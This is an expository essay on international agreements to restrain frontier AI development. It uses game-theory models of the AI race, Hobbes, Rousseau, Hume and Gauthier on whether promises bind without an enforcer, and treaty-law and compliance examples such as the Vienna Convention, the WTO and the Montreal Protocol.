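# Joint authorities for frontier AI, and whether promises can bind without an enforcer

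## What a joint authority is, and what it means for a promise to bind

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can build them, because training one takes scarce expertise and a vast amount of compute, the processing power of data centres full of specialised chips. Most developers are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and their main rivals are Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, identify the United States and China as the leading powers in the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the race as a contest between only two states, reasoning that so few places have the computing infrastructure and the talent.

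A joint authority for frontier AI would be a body that several states, or several developers, set up to make rules for these systems, inspect the work on them or restrain it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Any such arrangement would rest on promises. No higher power can make the United States and China keep a promise, and little can make companies keep their promises to each other unless a government steps in.

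### Why each may race though all share the risk

The prize for coming first could be large. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, mention influence over technical standards, new markets and military advantage. The dangers they list are new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of amateurs, a system that its makers cannot control, and a crisis between great powers that ends in war. Even a country that never raced would suffer these. A race between companies also puts outsiders at risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but each firm counts only its own lost profits and not the harm to others, so it has less reason to hold back than the public has to want it to.

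Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard table for setting this out. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
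| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at RAND in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names for the four payoffs: temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Exchanging promises to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so even if A believes B's promise, A still gains by breaking its own.

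The temptation might be 2 rather than 5, because a country that races alone also risks a disaster that would destroy it. Restraint is then A's best answer to restraint (3 against 2), while racing is still its best answer to racing (1 against 0). There are now two stable outcomes, a good one in which both sides hold back and a bad one in which both race, and each side wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A is confident enough to hold back when q is above one half.

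Abraham and colleagues model when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives A and the loser B. If both choose alike, each has an even chance of winning; if only one accelerates, the other wins with a smaller probability x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates when its rival doesn't therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2, so both countries race when c is 1, but mutual restraint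 is stable when c is 3. However large c is, a race remains possible in this model, because once one country accelerates, both lose c anyway and the other loses nothing more by joining in.

Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been peer reviewed, reach a more hopeful result because they assume that a state can reduce the danger by pausing alone. In their model the chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Whether states race depends on the ratio of the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to the value of winning safely. Take two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot. By their formulas, each state races whatever the other does if the ratio is below about 1.6, and each pauses even against a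 rival that races if it is above about 8.9. Between those values the states are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at middling risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk.

Others argue that the assurance game is already the right description. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes as in the second set of payoffs above, with mutual restraint first and lone restraint last. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is also a reason against it, because anyone who thinks that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's army must also think that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong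 post, argues that if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make the race a stag hunt.

These results depend on the value of c, which nobody has measured, and a government will in any case act on its own estimate of it. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. These are fair evidence of worry, but much weaker evidence that any leader would rather pause than win. Fear on one side is also not enough. Suppose A has the second set of payoffs and B still has the first. B will race whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such lopsided cases as a variety of the prisoner's dilemma.

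### Two senses of "binding"

A promise binds in law if the party that made it has a legal duty to keep it, and binds in practice if that party acts differently because it made the promise. The two senses are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about AI agreements is over how far a legal duty changes what the parties do.

The treaty is the main legally binding instrument between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. Article 26 sets out the basic rule that every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The rule cannot get its force from the convention, because the convention is itself a treaty and binds its parties only if the rule already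 holds. The United States also accepts the rule, although it signed the convention and never ratified it.

A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. States make many of them, and they are hard to tell apart from treaties, so the International Law Commission, the United Nations expert body that drafts rules on such questions, has taken up the subject. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee presented five draft conclusions (Fife, 2026). The Russian research centre ICLRC explains that the aim is to help states recognise such agreements and leave them non-binding. Companies cannot join treaties, so their promises to one another are either contracts under some country's law or political commitments, such as the White House Accord that six American technology companies signed in September 2026.

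A promise can bind in either sense without binding in the other. Germany, Italy and Japan all joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, a treaty that renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and all three began wars of conquest within little more than a decade. The Basel Committee's standards on bank capital have no legal force, yet regulators in many countries have written them into national rules.

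Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways a promise might change conduct if the legal duty alone does not. A commitment device changes the payoffs. A state that has promised in public loses credibility if it cheats, so cheating is worth less to it. Verification changes only what each side believes about the other. They doubt that any realistic device could change the order of the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake, so they hope to change beliefs instead.

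### What international law offers against a breach

A state injured by a breach may stop complying with the treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty on grounds the convention doesn't allow, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has many parties, any of the others may suspend it for themselves when the breach radically changes every party's position. A training cap, an agreed upper limit on the compute used to train one AI system, would plausibly fall under this rule, because a single unrestrained developer changes the position of all the others. In the payoff table, suspension moves the injured party from 0 to 1 and the offender from 5 to 1, but the offender suffers this loss only if the injured party can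 still catch up.

It may also temporarily stop performing another duty it owes the offender, for instance by withholding chips that a trade agreement obliges it to supply. Lawyers call such steps countermeasures. Under Article 49 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), they may be used only to bring the offender back to its obligations, and they must be reversible as far as possible. Article 51 adds that they must be commensurate with the injury. They may not involve force. Proportion is hard to judge when the injury is a heightened risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

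The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but it can decide a case only if both sides have consented. They can consent through a treaty, a special agreement to submit the dispute, or a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force. An AI treaty could include a clause giving the Court jurisdiction, but the leading states would have to agree to it.

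The United Nations Security Council can back the Court's judgments by ordering sanctions or authorising force, but each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a resolution that called for compliance with the judgment. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, could each veto enforcement of a judgment against themselves.

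### Seeing a breach and punishing it

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement means that someone with the power to do so penalizes a breach or stops it. Which one an agreement needs depends on the game. Suppose inspectors could show A beyond doubt that B is holding back. If the temptation is 2, A holds back too. If it is 5, A has learned that it can take 5 instead of 3, and this knowledge helps only if the two will meet again and cheating now would leave A worse off later.

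Enforcement changes the payoffs. A penalty greater than 2 for racing makes racing alone worth less than 3, so restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But the penalty applies only if someone detects the breach. If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect on average, so weaker inspection requires harsher punishment.

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could rely mostly on verification. If states understand the danger, they argue, none will want to cheat on a rival that is holding back, and inspection can be far from perfect. They contrast this with the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But one of their own examples suggests a stricter standard for inspectors. They imagine an American government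 that sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it regards as equally bad. That government would build, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, so inspectors would have to make it more than 90 per cent sure that China was not building. If racing were more dangerous, less certainty would be enough. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities secret for a time before releasing them, since a cheat can build up a longer lead before its rival responds.

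A joint authority might do four things. It could set standards, such as the level of a training cap. It could inspect, by counting chips, visiting data centres or testing systems before release. It could decide whether a training run broke the cap and what should follow. And it could punish, for example by cutting an offender off from chips. An authority need not have all four powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and its board decides whether a state has broken its obligations, but it leaves serious punishment to governments and the Security Council. Some intergovernmental work on AI is more modest still, such as the network of national safety institutes that governments agreed at Seoul in 2024 to form.

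People hold four main views on whether promises about frontier AI could bind in practice. Some think a promise counts for little without enforcement, so an authority that could not punish breaches would fail when it mattered. Others think parties will keep a promise without an enforcer, as long as each expects that breaking it would lose them more in cooperation than they would gain. Many international lawyers believe that law binds mainly through consent and habit, and that states keep most of their treaties without anyone forcing them to. Sceptics of AI agreements expect none to hold, because the gains from cheating would be too large and the cheating too easy to hide.

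## The view that promises need a power to enforce them

The best-known argument that a promise needs an enforcer comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes asks how people would behave without a government. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with helpers, so nobody would be safe and everyone would have reason to strike first. He calls this condition war, a term he uses for a known readiness to fight as well as for actual fighting.

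### Why the first to perform takes the risk

Hobbes calls an agreement a covenant when at least one party trusts the other to do its part later. Suppose two enemies agree to disarm and one must go first. Once it has disarmed, the other has what it wanted, and its promise is its only reason to disarm too. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people also fear some power that can compel them. Without such a power, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". So where there is no government, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed. A government removes that suspicion because it can force the second party to perform, so the first has no excuse for holding back.

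Hobbes's readers often forget his condition that the suspicion must come from something that happened after the promise, such as a new fact or a sign that the other side does not mean to perform. A fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing. If the United States signed a halt on frontier AI while already distrusting China, it could not later cite that distrust to justify leaving, though it could cite a newly discovered data centre. In practice the condition restrains states less than it seems to, because without a common judge each party decides for itself whether its fears are reasonable, and rivals that spy on each other will usually have new facts to cite.

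Hobbes thinks only two things can hold people to their word: pride in not needing to break it, and fear of the consequences. He considers pride too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth or command, so covenants must depend on fear. In chapter 15, he says the punishment must be greater than the benefit a party expects from breaking the covenant, which is the same condition a penalty had to meet in the payoff table above. In chapter 17, he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He doesn't think an alliance can enforce covenants, because allies who unite against an enemy fall out once the enemy has gone. He argues that people must instead hand over all their strength to one man or one assembly, which can then compel every one of them.

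### The Foole's question

In chapter 15 Hobbes answers an imagined opponent, the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a promise when they would gain by breaking it. The Foole is thinking particularly of a breach that gains the offender so much that he no longer has to fear what others can do to him.

Hobbes's reply covers only cases where the other party has already performed or some power can enforce the promise. He gives two reasons for keeping it. First, if breaking a promise is likely to ruin you, a lucky outcome does not make it reasonable. Second, nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who breaks his word shows that he thinks this reasonable. He can therefore stay in an alliance only if its members fail to see the danger, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their mistake.

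This second reason applies even without a sovereign, since the punishment is the loss of allies. So Hobbes himself allows that it can be rational to keep a promise that nobody enforces, at least after the other side has kept its part. But this reason does not help the party that must go first, because that party cannot know whether the other will accept it.

For frontier AI, the hard case is the one the Foole had in mind. A state that secretly broke a halt and was the first to build a controllable superintelligence might no longer need allies. Hobbes considers a similar case, a man who takes a crown by rebellion. He answers that the rebel could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and that his success would teach others to rebel against him. This is a good answer if success is very unlikely, but a government that put its chance of lasting dominance at one half would find it much less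 persuasive. Later rebels could also do little to a ruler whom no one could overthrow.

### Whether the argument applies to states

Hobbes distinguishes states from individuals in chapter 13. He writes that kings face each other like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their spies at work. But he adds that their forts and garrisons protect their subjects' industry, so their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals would suffer without a government. He does not call for a sovereign over the kings.

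The reservation weakens the case for a general world government. Individuals submit to a sovereign because life without one is unbearable, whereas states can live without one and are harder to destroy than a person is to kill. But the argument about covenants still holds, because promises between kings are no safer than other promises. Kings are just better able to survive a betrayal. Hobbes does hold that a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it, but only until a new and just cause of fear arises.

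The reservation also depends on the fact that, in Hobbes's century, rivalry between states protected their subjects more than it endangered them. An AI race might do the opposite, because the dangers that Abraham and colleagues list would fall on the people the race was supposed to protect. Hobbes's reasoning would then support an authority over AI, though not over everything else that states do. Even that authority would need enough force to compel the United States or China, and a body with that much force might not stay limited to AI.

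### Rousseau on the princes who would refuse

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French clergyman, began publishing a plan to end war in Europe through a federation of its rulers. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau restated the plan and then judged it in *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe*. Spector (2008) warns that it is hard to tell how much of the restatement is Rousseau's own, but the judgement is plainly his. It was published in 1782, after his death.

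The restated plan follows Hobbes's logic closely. The federation must include all the important powers, make laws that bind them, have the force to make them obey, and prevent members from leaving at will. If a member defied its decisions, or merely prepared for war, all the others would attack it at their common expense until it submitted. The rulers would share nineteen votes, and the plan would work only if no single ruler could resist the rest.

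Rousseau found the reasoning sound and the benefits beyond dispute. He thought the federation would last for ever if it existed for a single day, but that the princes who would then defend it would fight any attempt to create it. They believed their interest lay in independence, though it really lay in peace. Peace would also benefit every prince equally, and a ruler who wants to be stronger than his neighbours values only what they do not get. Ministers had reason to object too, because war made them indispensable. Saint-Pierre had expected a congress to sign his articles as soon as it saw them. Rousseau concluded that the task was "not to write books but to raise armies", because only force could create the federation.

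Anyone who thinks that promises need an enforcer faces a serious difficulty, because states would have to create the enforcer by agreement, and no one could enforce that agreement. The United States met this problem in 1946, when its Baruch Plan proposed an international authority over atomic energy. Frontier AI adds a difficulty that Saint-Pierre's Europe did not have, because two states lead the field. If either broke an agreement, the coalition against it would consist largely of the other, and using force would mean a war between them. C. E. Vaughan, introducing his translation of the essays in *Rousseau on War* (1917), saw no chance that soldiers would fight their own countrymen on a federation's orders.

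### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

States keep most of their treaties, and most breaches go unpunished, which looks like evidence against Hobbes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this record but deny that it shows enforcement is unimportant. They were answering scholars such as the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who blamed most breaches on unclear rules, weak administration or changed circumstances.

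They illustrate their objection with school orchestras. A member of a school board finds that her district's orchestras, which have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, make as few mistakes as those in the next district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that states sign treaties that are easy to keep.

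Downs and colleagues compare treaties by depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To see why depth matters, suppose that a treaty of depth *d* is worth *d* a year to each party. A party that cheats for one year while the other complies gains an extra *d*². The other party then suspends the treaty for some years, and the cheat loses *d* in each of them. Each year counts for 5 per cent less than the year before, as in the model that Downs and colleagues use.

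| Depth | Yearly benefit of the treaty | Extra gain from a year's cheating | Years of suspension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 31 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | no length is enough |

A cheat who is suspended permanently loses 19 times the yearly benefit, so the threat of suspension cannot protect a treaty deeper than 19. Parties that want a deeper treaty must find another punishment or settle for a shallower one. Downs and colleagues find the same pattern for two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. Both results depend on temptation growing faster than the benefit as the treaty deepens. If the two grew in proportion, the same length of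 suspension would protect a treaty of any depth.

Injured states can punish a breach themselves, without a central authority, and Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective schemes work this way. But they insist that the offender must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, whatever harm it did to the victim. International law instead requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury. A lawful response could therefore be too small to deter a breach that brings the offender a large gain but does the victim only modest harm.

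Their evidence comes partly from trade. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which approves retaliation unless every member objects. A strong member can refuse to create an enforcer, but it can also disable part of an existing one, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

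Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers discharged many times more oil than the rules allowed. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But inspectors can also see a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from punishment and how much from better verification.

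The record in arms control is less clear. Many of the treaties were shallow. SALT II, the second strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties that removed whole classes of missiles, or cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, look deep, and they contained no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have built without the treaties. They may be right, but if they can attribute every deep treaty that lacked an enforcer to a change of interests, history can hardly test their theory. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

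### What a halt on frontier AI would need

A treaty to halt development would be very deep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft, would restrict research as well as training, and its inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that broad limits would also mean forgoing the benefits of more advanced systems. States would give up something they badly want, and one that cheated might gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

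Each year, the same limit would also hold states further below what they could have built without the halt, because chips and training methods would have kept improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related effect, in which compute grows during a pause, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other side has less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months.

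The draft agreement would begin with transparency and confidence-building and move in stages to a full halt. That may be the only politically possible route, and the early stages could build up the means of inspection. But if Downs and colleagues are right, years of perfect compliance with the early stages would reveal little about whether states would obey the halt. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which would have to harm a great power more than it hoped to gain from leading in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also describes a stronger arrangement, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would give them some power to enforce the agreement without a world government, though it could not stop a secret data centre outside the scheme.

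A treaty's depth does not by itself determine how much enforcement it needs. If the race is an assurance game, two governments that trust each other to halt could keep even a very deep treaty with little punishment. But their fear of a race would have to last through changes of government and any discovery that made advanced AI look safer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing is weak, but they accept that enforcement becomes central if the temptation to race is greater than they think.

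## The view that a promise can enforce itself

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that self-interest is enough to make strangers keep their agreements, even before they have a government, if they expect to go on dealing with one another. He did not rely on generosity, which he thought was mostly limited to family and friends. In modern terms, he describes a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep because of how the others would respond to a breach.

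### Two rowers and two farmers

Hume describes two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each rows because the other does, and neither would gain by stopping, since one oar would only turn the boat in circles. Hume calls this a convention, a sense of common interest that both men express and both know about. The rowers are in an assurance game, and each can see at once if the other stops.

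Hume's two farmers have a harder problem. One man's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but whoever helps first must rely on the other to return the favour, which is Hobbes's problem of the party that must perform first. The farmers have no kindness for each other and expect no gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

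Hume answers that a farmer who has received help returns it because there will be other harvests and other neighbours, and he foresees what he would lose by refusing. A promise strengthens this motive. Stating an intention only reports a motive the speaker already has, whereas by promising he accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. Hume thinks this self-interest is the original reason for keeping promises, and moral feeling adds to it later.

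The penalty hurts more when the offender will need other people's trust more. Hume thought nations need each other less than individuals do, so he was more willing to excuse a prince for breaking his word than a private person. He also thought conventions gain strength slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that breaches cause. Rivals in frontier AI may not get many chances to learn this way.

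### How patient the parties must be

The payoff table for A and B makes Hume's argument exact. Call the temptation to race alone T (5), the reward for mutual restraint R (3) and the payoff from mutual racing P (1). Suppose the two rivals face the same choice every year. Let the discount factor d (not the depth of a treaty here) be the weight a party gives to a payoff one year away. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the contest will end before next year's payoff arrives. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, and sees a 10 per cent yearly chance that the contest will end, has a d of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

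Suppose each side holds back until it discovers a breach and then races for ever. A party that keeps the agreement gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. This assumes that the rival discovers a breach after one year. If the detection lag is k years, the cheat collects T in each of those years, and the condition becomes

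dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Detection lag (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The quantity dᵏ is the weight a party gives today to the year its punishment would begin. With these payoffs, a party will keep the agreement only if that year counts at least half as much as the present one. A government with a d of 0.86 would therefore keep it if it expected discovery within four years. If the government thought the contest had a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, its d would fall to about 0.67, and even a two-year lag would be too long.

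Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time. He points out that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, cheating would bring no gain. His formula shows why unequal terms are fragile. If an agreement gave A 4 and B 2, instead of 3 each, A would need a d of only 0.25, but B would need 0.75, or 0.93 with a four-year lag.

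Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. Permanent racing is also stable at every value of d, because neither side gains by holding back alone. The threat to race for ever is hard to believe, too. Once the offender has stopped, both sides would do better to forgive and return to 3 than to stay at 1, and a party that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear punishment.

A milder rule is tit for tat, under which each side copies the other's last move. An offender can then return to cooperation by holding back for a year while its rival races. It gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so deterrence requires more patience than under the harsher rule, with d at least two thirds even if the lag is only one year. Tit for tat also makes false alarms dangerous, because a side that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will race, the rival will race in response, and the two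 may go on retaliating in turn.

If both sides knew which year would be the last, neither would have anything to lose by racing in that year. They would then have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start. Fearon thinks this problem matters little in practice, because it disappears if the sides are even slightly unsure about the date. Nobody knows when an AI race would end, but a government that thinks the end is near has a low d, which is enough to make it cheat.

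### When one breach could decide the contest

In the calculation so far, discovery eventually costs the cheat its advantage. A state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might keep its advantage after everyone knew. Let W be what the winner receives in each year after discovery. The cheat then gets, as a weighted average over all years,

(1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏW.

If T and W are both greater than R, this average is greater than R for any value of d, so a state does better by cheating however patient it is. For example, if T is 5 and W is 4, cheating yields an average of between 4 and 5 a year, against 3 for restraint. If W is larger than T, a more patient state has even more reason to cheat.

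A secret project can fail. Suppose a perfectly patient state has a probability p of winning W for ever, and otherwise ends up in a permanent race worth P. It holds back only if pW + (1 − p)P is no more than R. If W is 5, the state will hold back when its chance of success is at most one half, but if W is 21, that limit falls to one in ten. Inspectors could still protect such an agreement by keeping p low. Evidence that the winner would probably lose control of its own system could also protect it, by lowering the expected value of winning.

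Fearon notes the same problem in agreements to end civil wars. A faction that takes control of the state can use a single breach to destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, leaving them unable to retaliate, so tit for tat cannot protect a power-sharing agreement of this kind.

### Whether it pays to be the kind of party that keeps its word

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping a promise can be rational even if the parties will never meet again. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at that moment, so it breaks a promise whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement if it expects the other party to do the same. If everyone could see which kind of agent they were dealing with, constrained maximisers would cooperate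 with each other and get 3. Straightforward maximisers would get only 1, because nobody would trust them enough to give them the chance to get 5.

Gauthier accepts that real people are only partly readable. Let h be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and u the probability that one of them mistakes a cheat for its own kind. With the payoffs in the table, constrained maximisers do better on average when

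m/u > 2 + (1 − h)/(2h).

If half the population is of this kind, they must recognise each other at least two and a half times as often as cheats fool them. If only one in ten is, they must do so more than 6.5 times as often. Even if they always recognised each other, the rate at which cheats fooled them would then have to be below about 15 per cent.

The main objection is that this shows only that having the disposition is beneficial. Once the other party has committed itself, the disposition brings no further benefit, and breaking the promise still brings 5 instead of 3. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) states the objection in general form, arguing that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act in a certain way even though it would be irrational to act that way when the time came. Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it, but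 this seems to assume what the critics deny.

Gauthier's argument faces a more practical difficulty when applied to states, because it requires a state's rivals to know what it would do if it saw an opportunity to win. Rivals can learn something about a government's intentions from its laws, its budgets and their own spies, but only about the present government, and its successor may have a different disposition. Inspectors who count chips, by contrast, need only find out what a state is doing.

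### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

In the 1980s, political scientists used repeated play to explain how states cooperate without a world government. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), argue that cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they care about the future and how many of them there are. A larger group has more trouble identifying a cheat, punishing only that cheat and finding a member willing to take on the burden of punishing. International institutions can help with all this, even if they cannot compel anyone, by defining what counts as a breach, gathering information about conduct and giving states a setting in which they expect to meet again.

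The American legal scholar Andrew Guzman separates the motives for compliance more carefully in *How International Law Works* (2008). According to the political scientist Thompson, Guzman tries to show that even selfish states with no attachment to international law often have reason to obey it. They may fear that other states will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation), or that they will look untrustworthy and fail to find partners later (reputation).

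Reciprocity is the easiest threat to believe, because the injured party also gains by carrying it out. If B races, A gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Retaliation usually hurts the punisher too. A country that stops selling chips to an offender loses the sales, and if many countries are injured, each would prefer that another make the sacrifice. Reputation requires no such sacrifice, because other governments just expect less of the offender and ask for stricter terms. But they have to learn of the breach and think it relevant to their own dealings with the offender. If a country has a good record in trade, its trading partners may not care about its bad record in arms control.

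These wider losses make the condition for restraint easier to meet. If an offender whose breach is discovered also loses L a year in its other dealings, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + L). With L at 4, the ratio falls from one half to one quarter, and the d needed with a four-year lag falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

These motives do little to enforce some treaties. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a blog post about Guzman's book, gives the example of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court. Reciprocity is of little use there, because if one member shelters a war criminal, the others gain nothing by sheltering criminals of their own. An agreement on frontier AI could contain the same kind of duty, such as a duty to test systems for dangerous abilities. If a rival stopped testing, a state that stopped its own tests in reply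 would mainly endanger its own people, so this duty would need some other penalty. A state could, however, answer a breach of a training cap by exceeding the cap itself.

### Outcasting and the ozone layer

The American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe a penalty of this kind in *Outcasting* (2011). Outcasting punishes a breach without force, by shutting the offender out of the benefits of cooperation. They were answering people who argue that international law isn't really law because it has no police. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police, and the Church enforced much of its own law by excommunication. Hathaway and Shapiro also count the retaliation that the World Trade Organization authorises as outcasting.

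Their examples include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying the layer. Every country would benefit from a thicker ozone layer whether or not it cut its own CFCs, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others. Production could also move to countries outside the treaty and cancel out the members' cuts.

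Article 4 of the protocol addresses both problems by limiting trade. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and, after amendments, exports to them. They also had to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals. A non-member was exempt if the members agreed that it was following the same controls. A country that stayed outside could keep using CFCs, but it would lose suppliers and customers.

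The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that these limits helped make the treaty self-enforcing. In his account, such a treaty must deter countries from staying out as well as from cheating, and its members must want to punish countries that do either. Members wanted to enforce the trade limits because the limits kept their industries from losing business to outsiders who used the banned chemicals.

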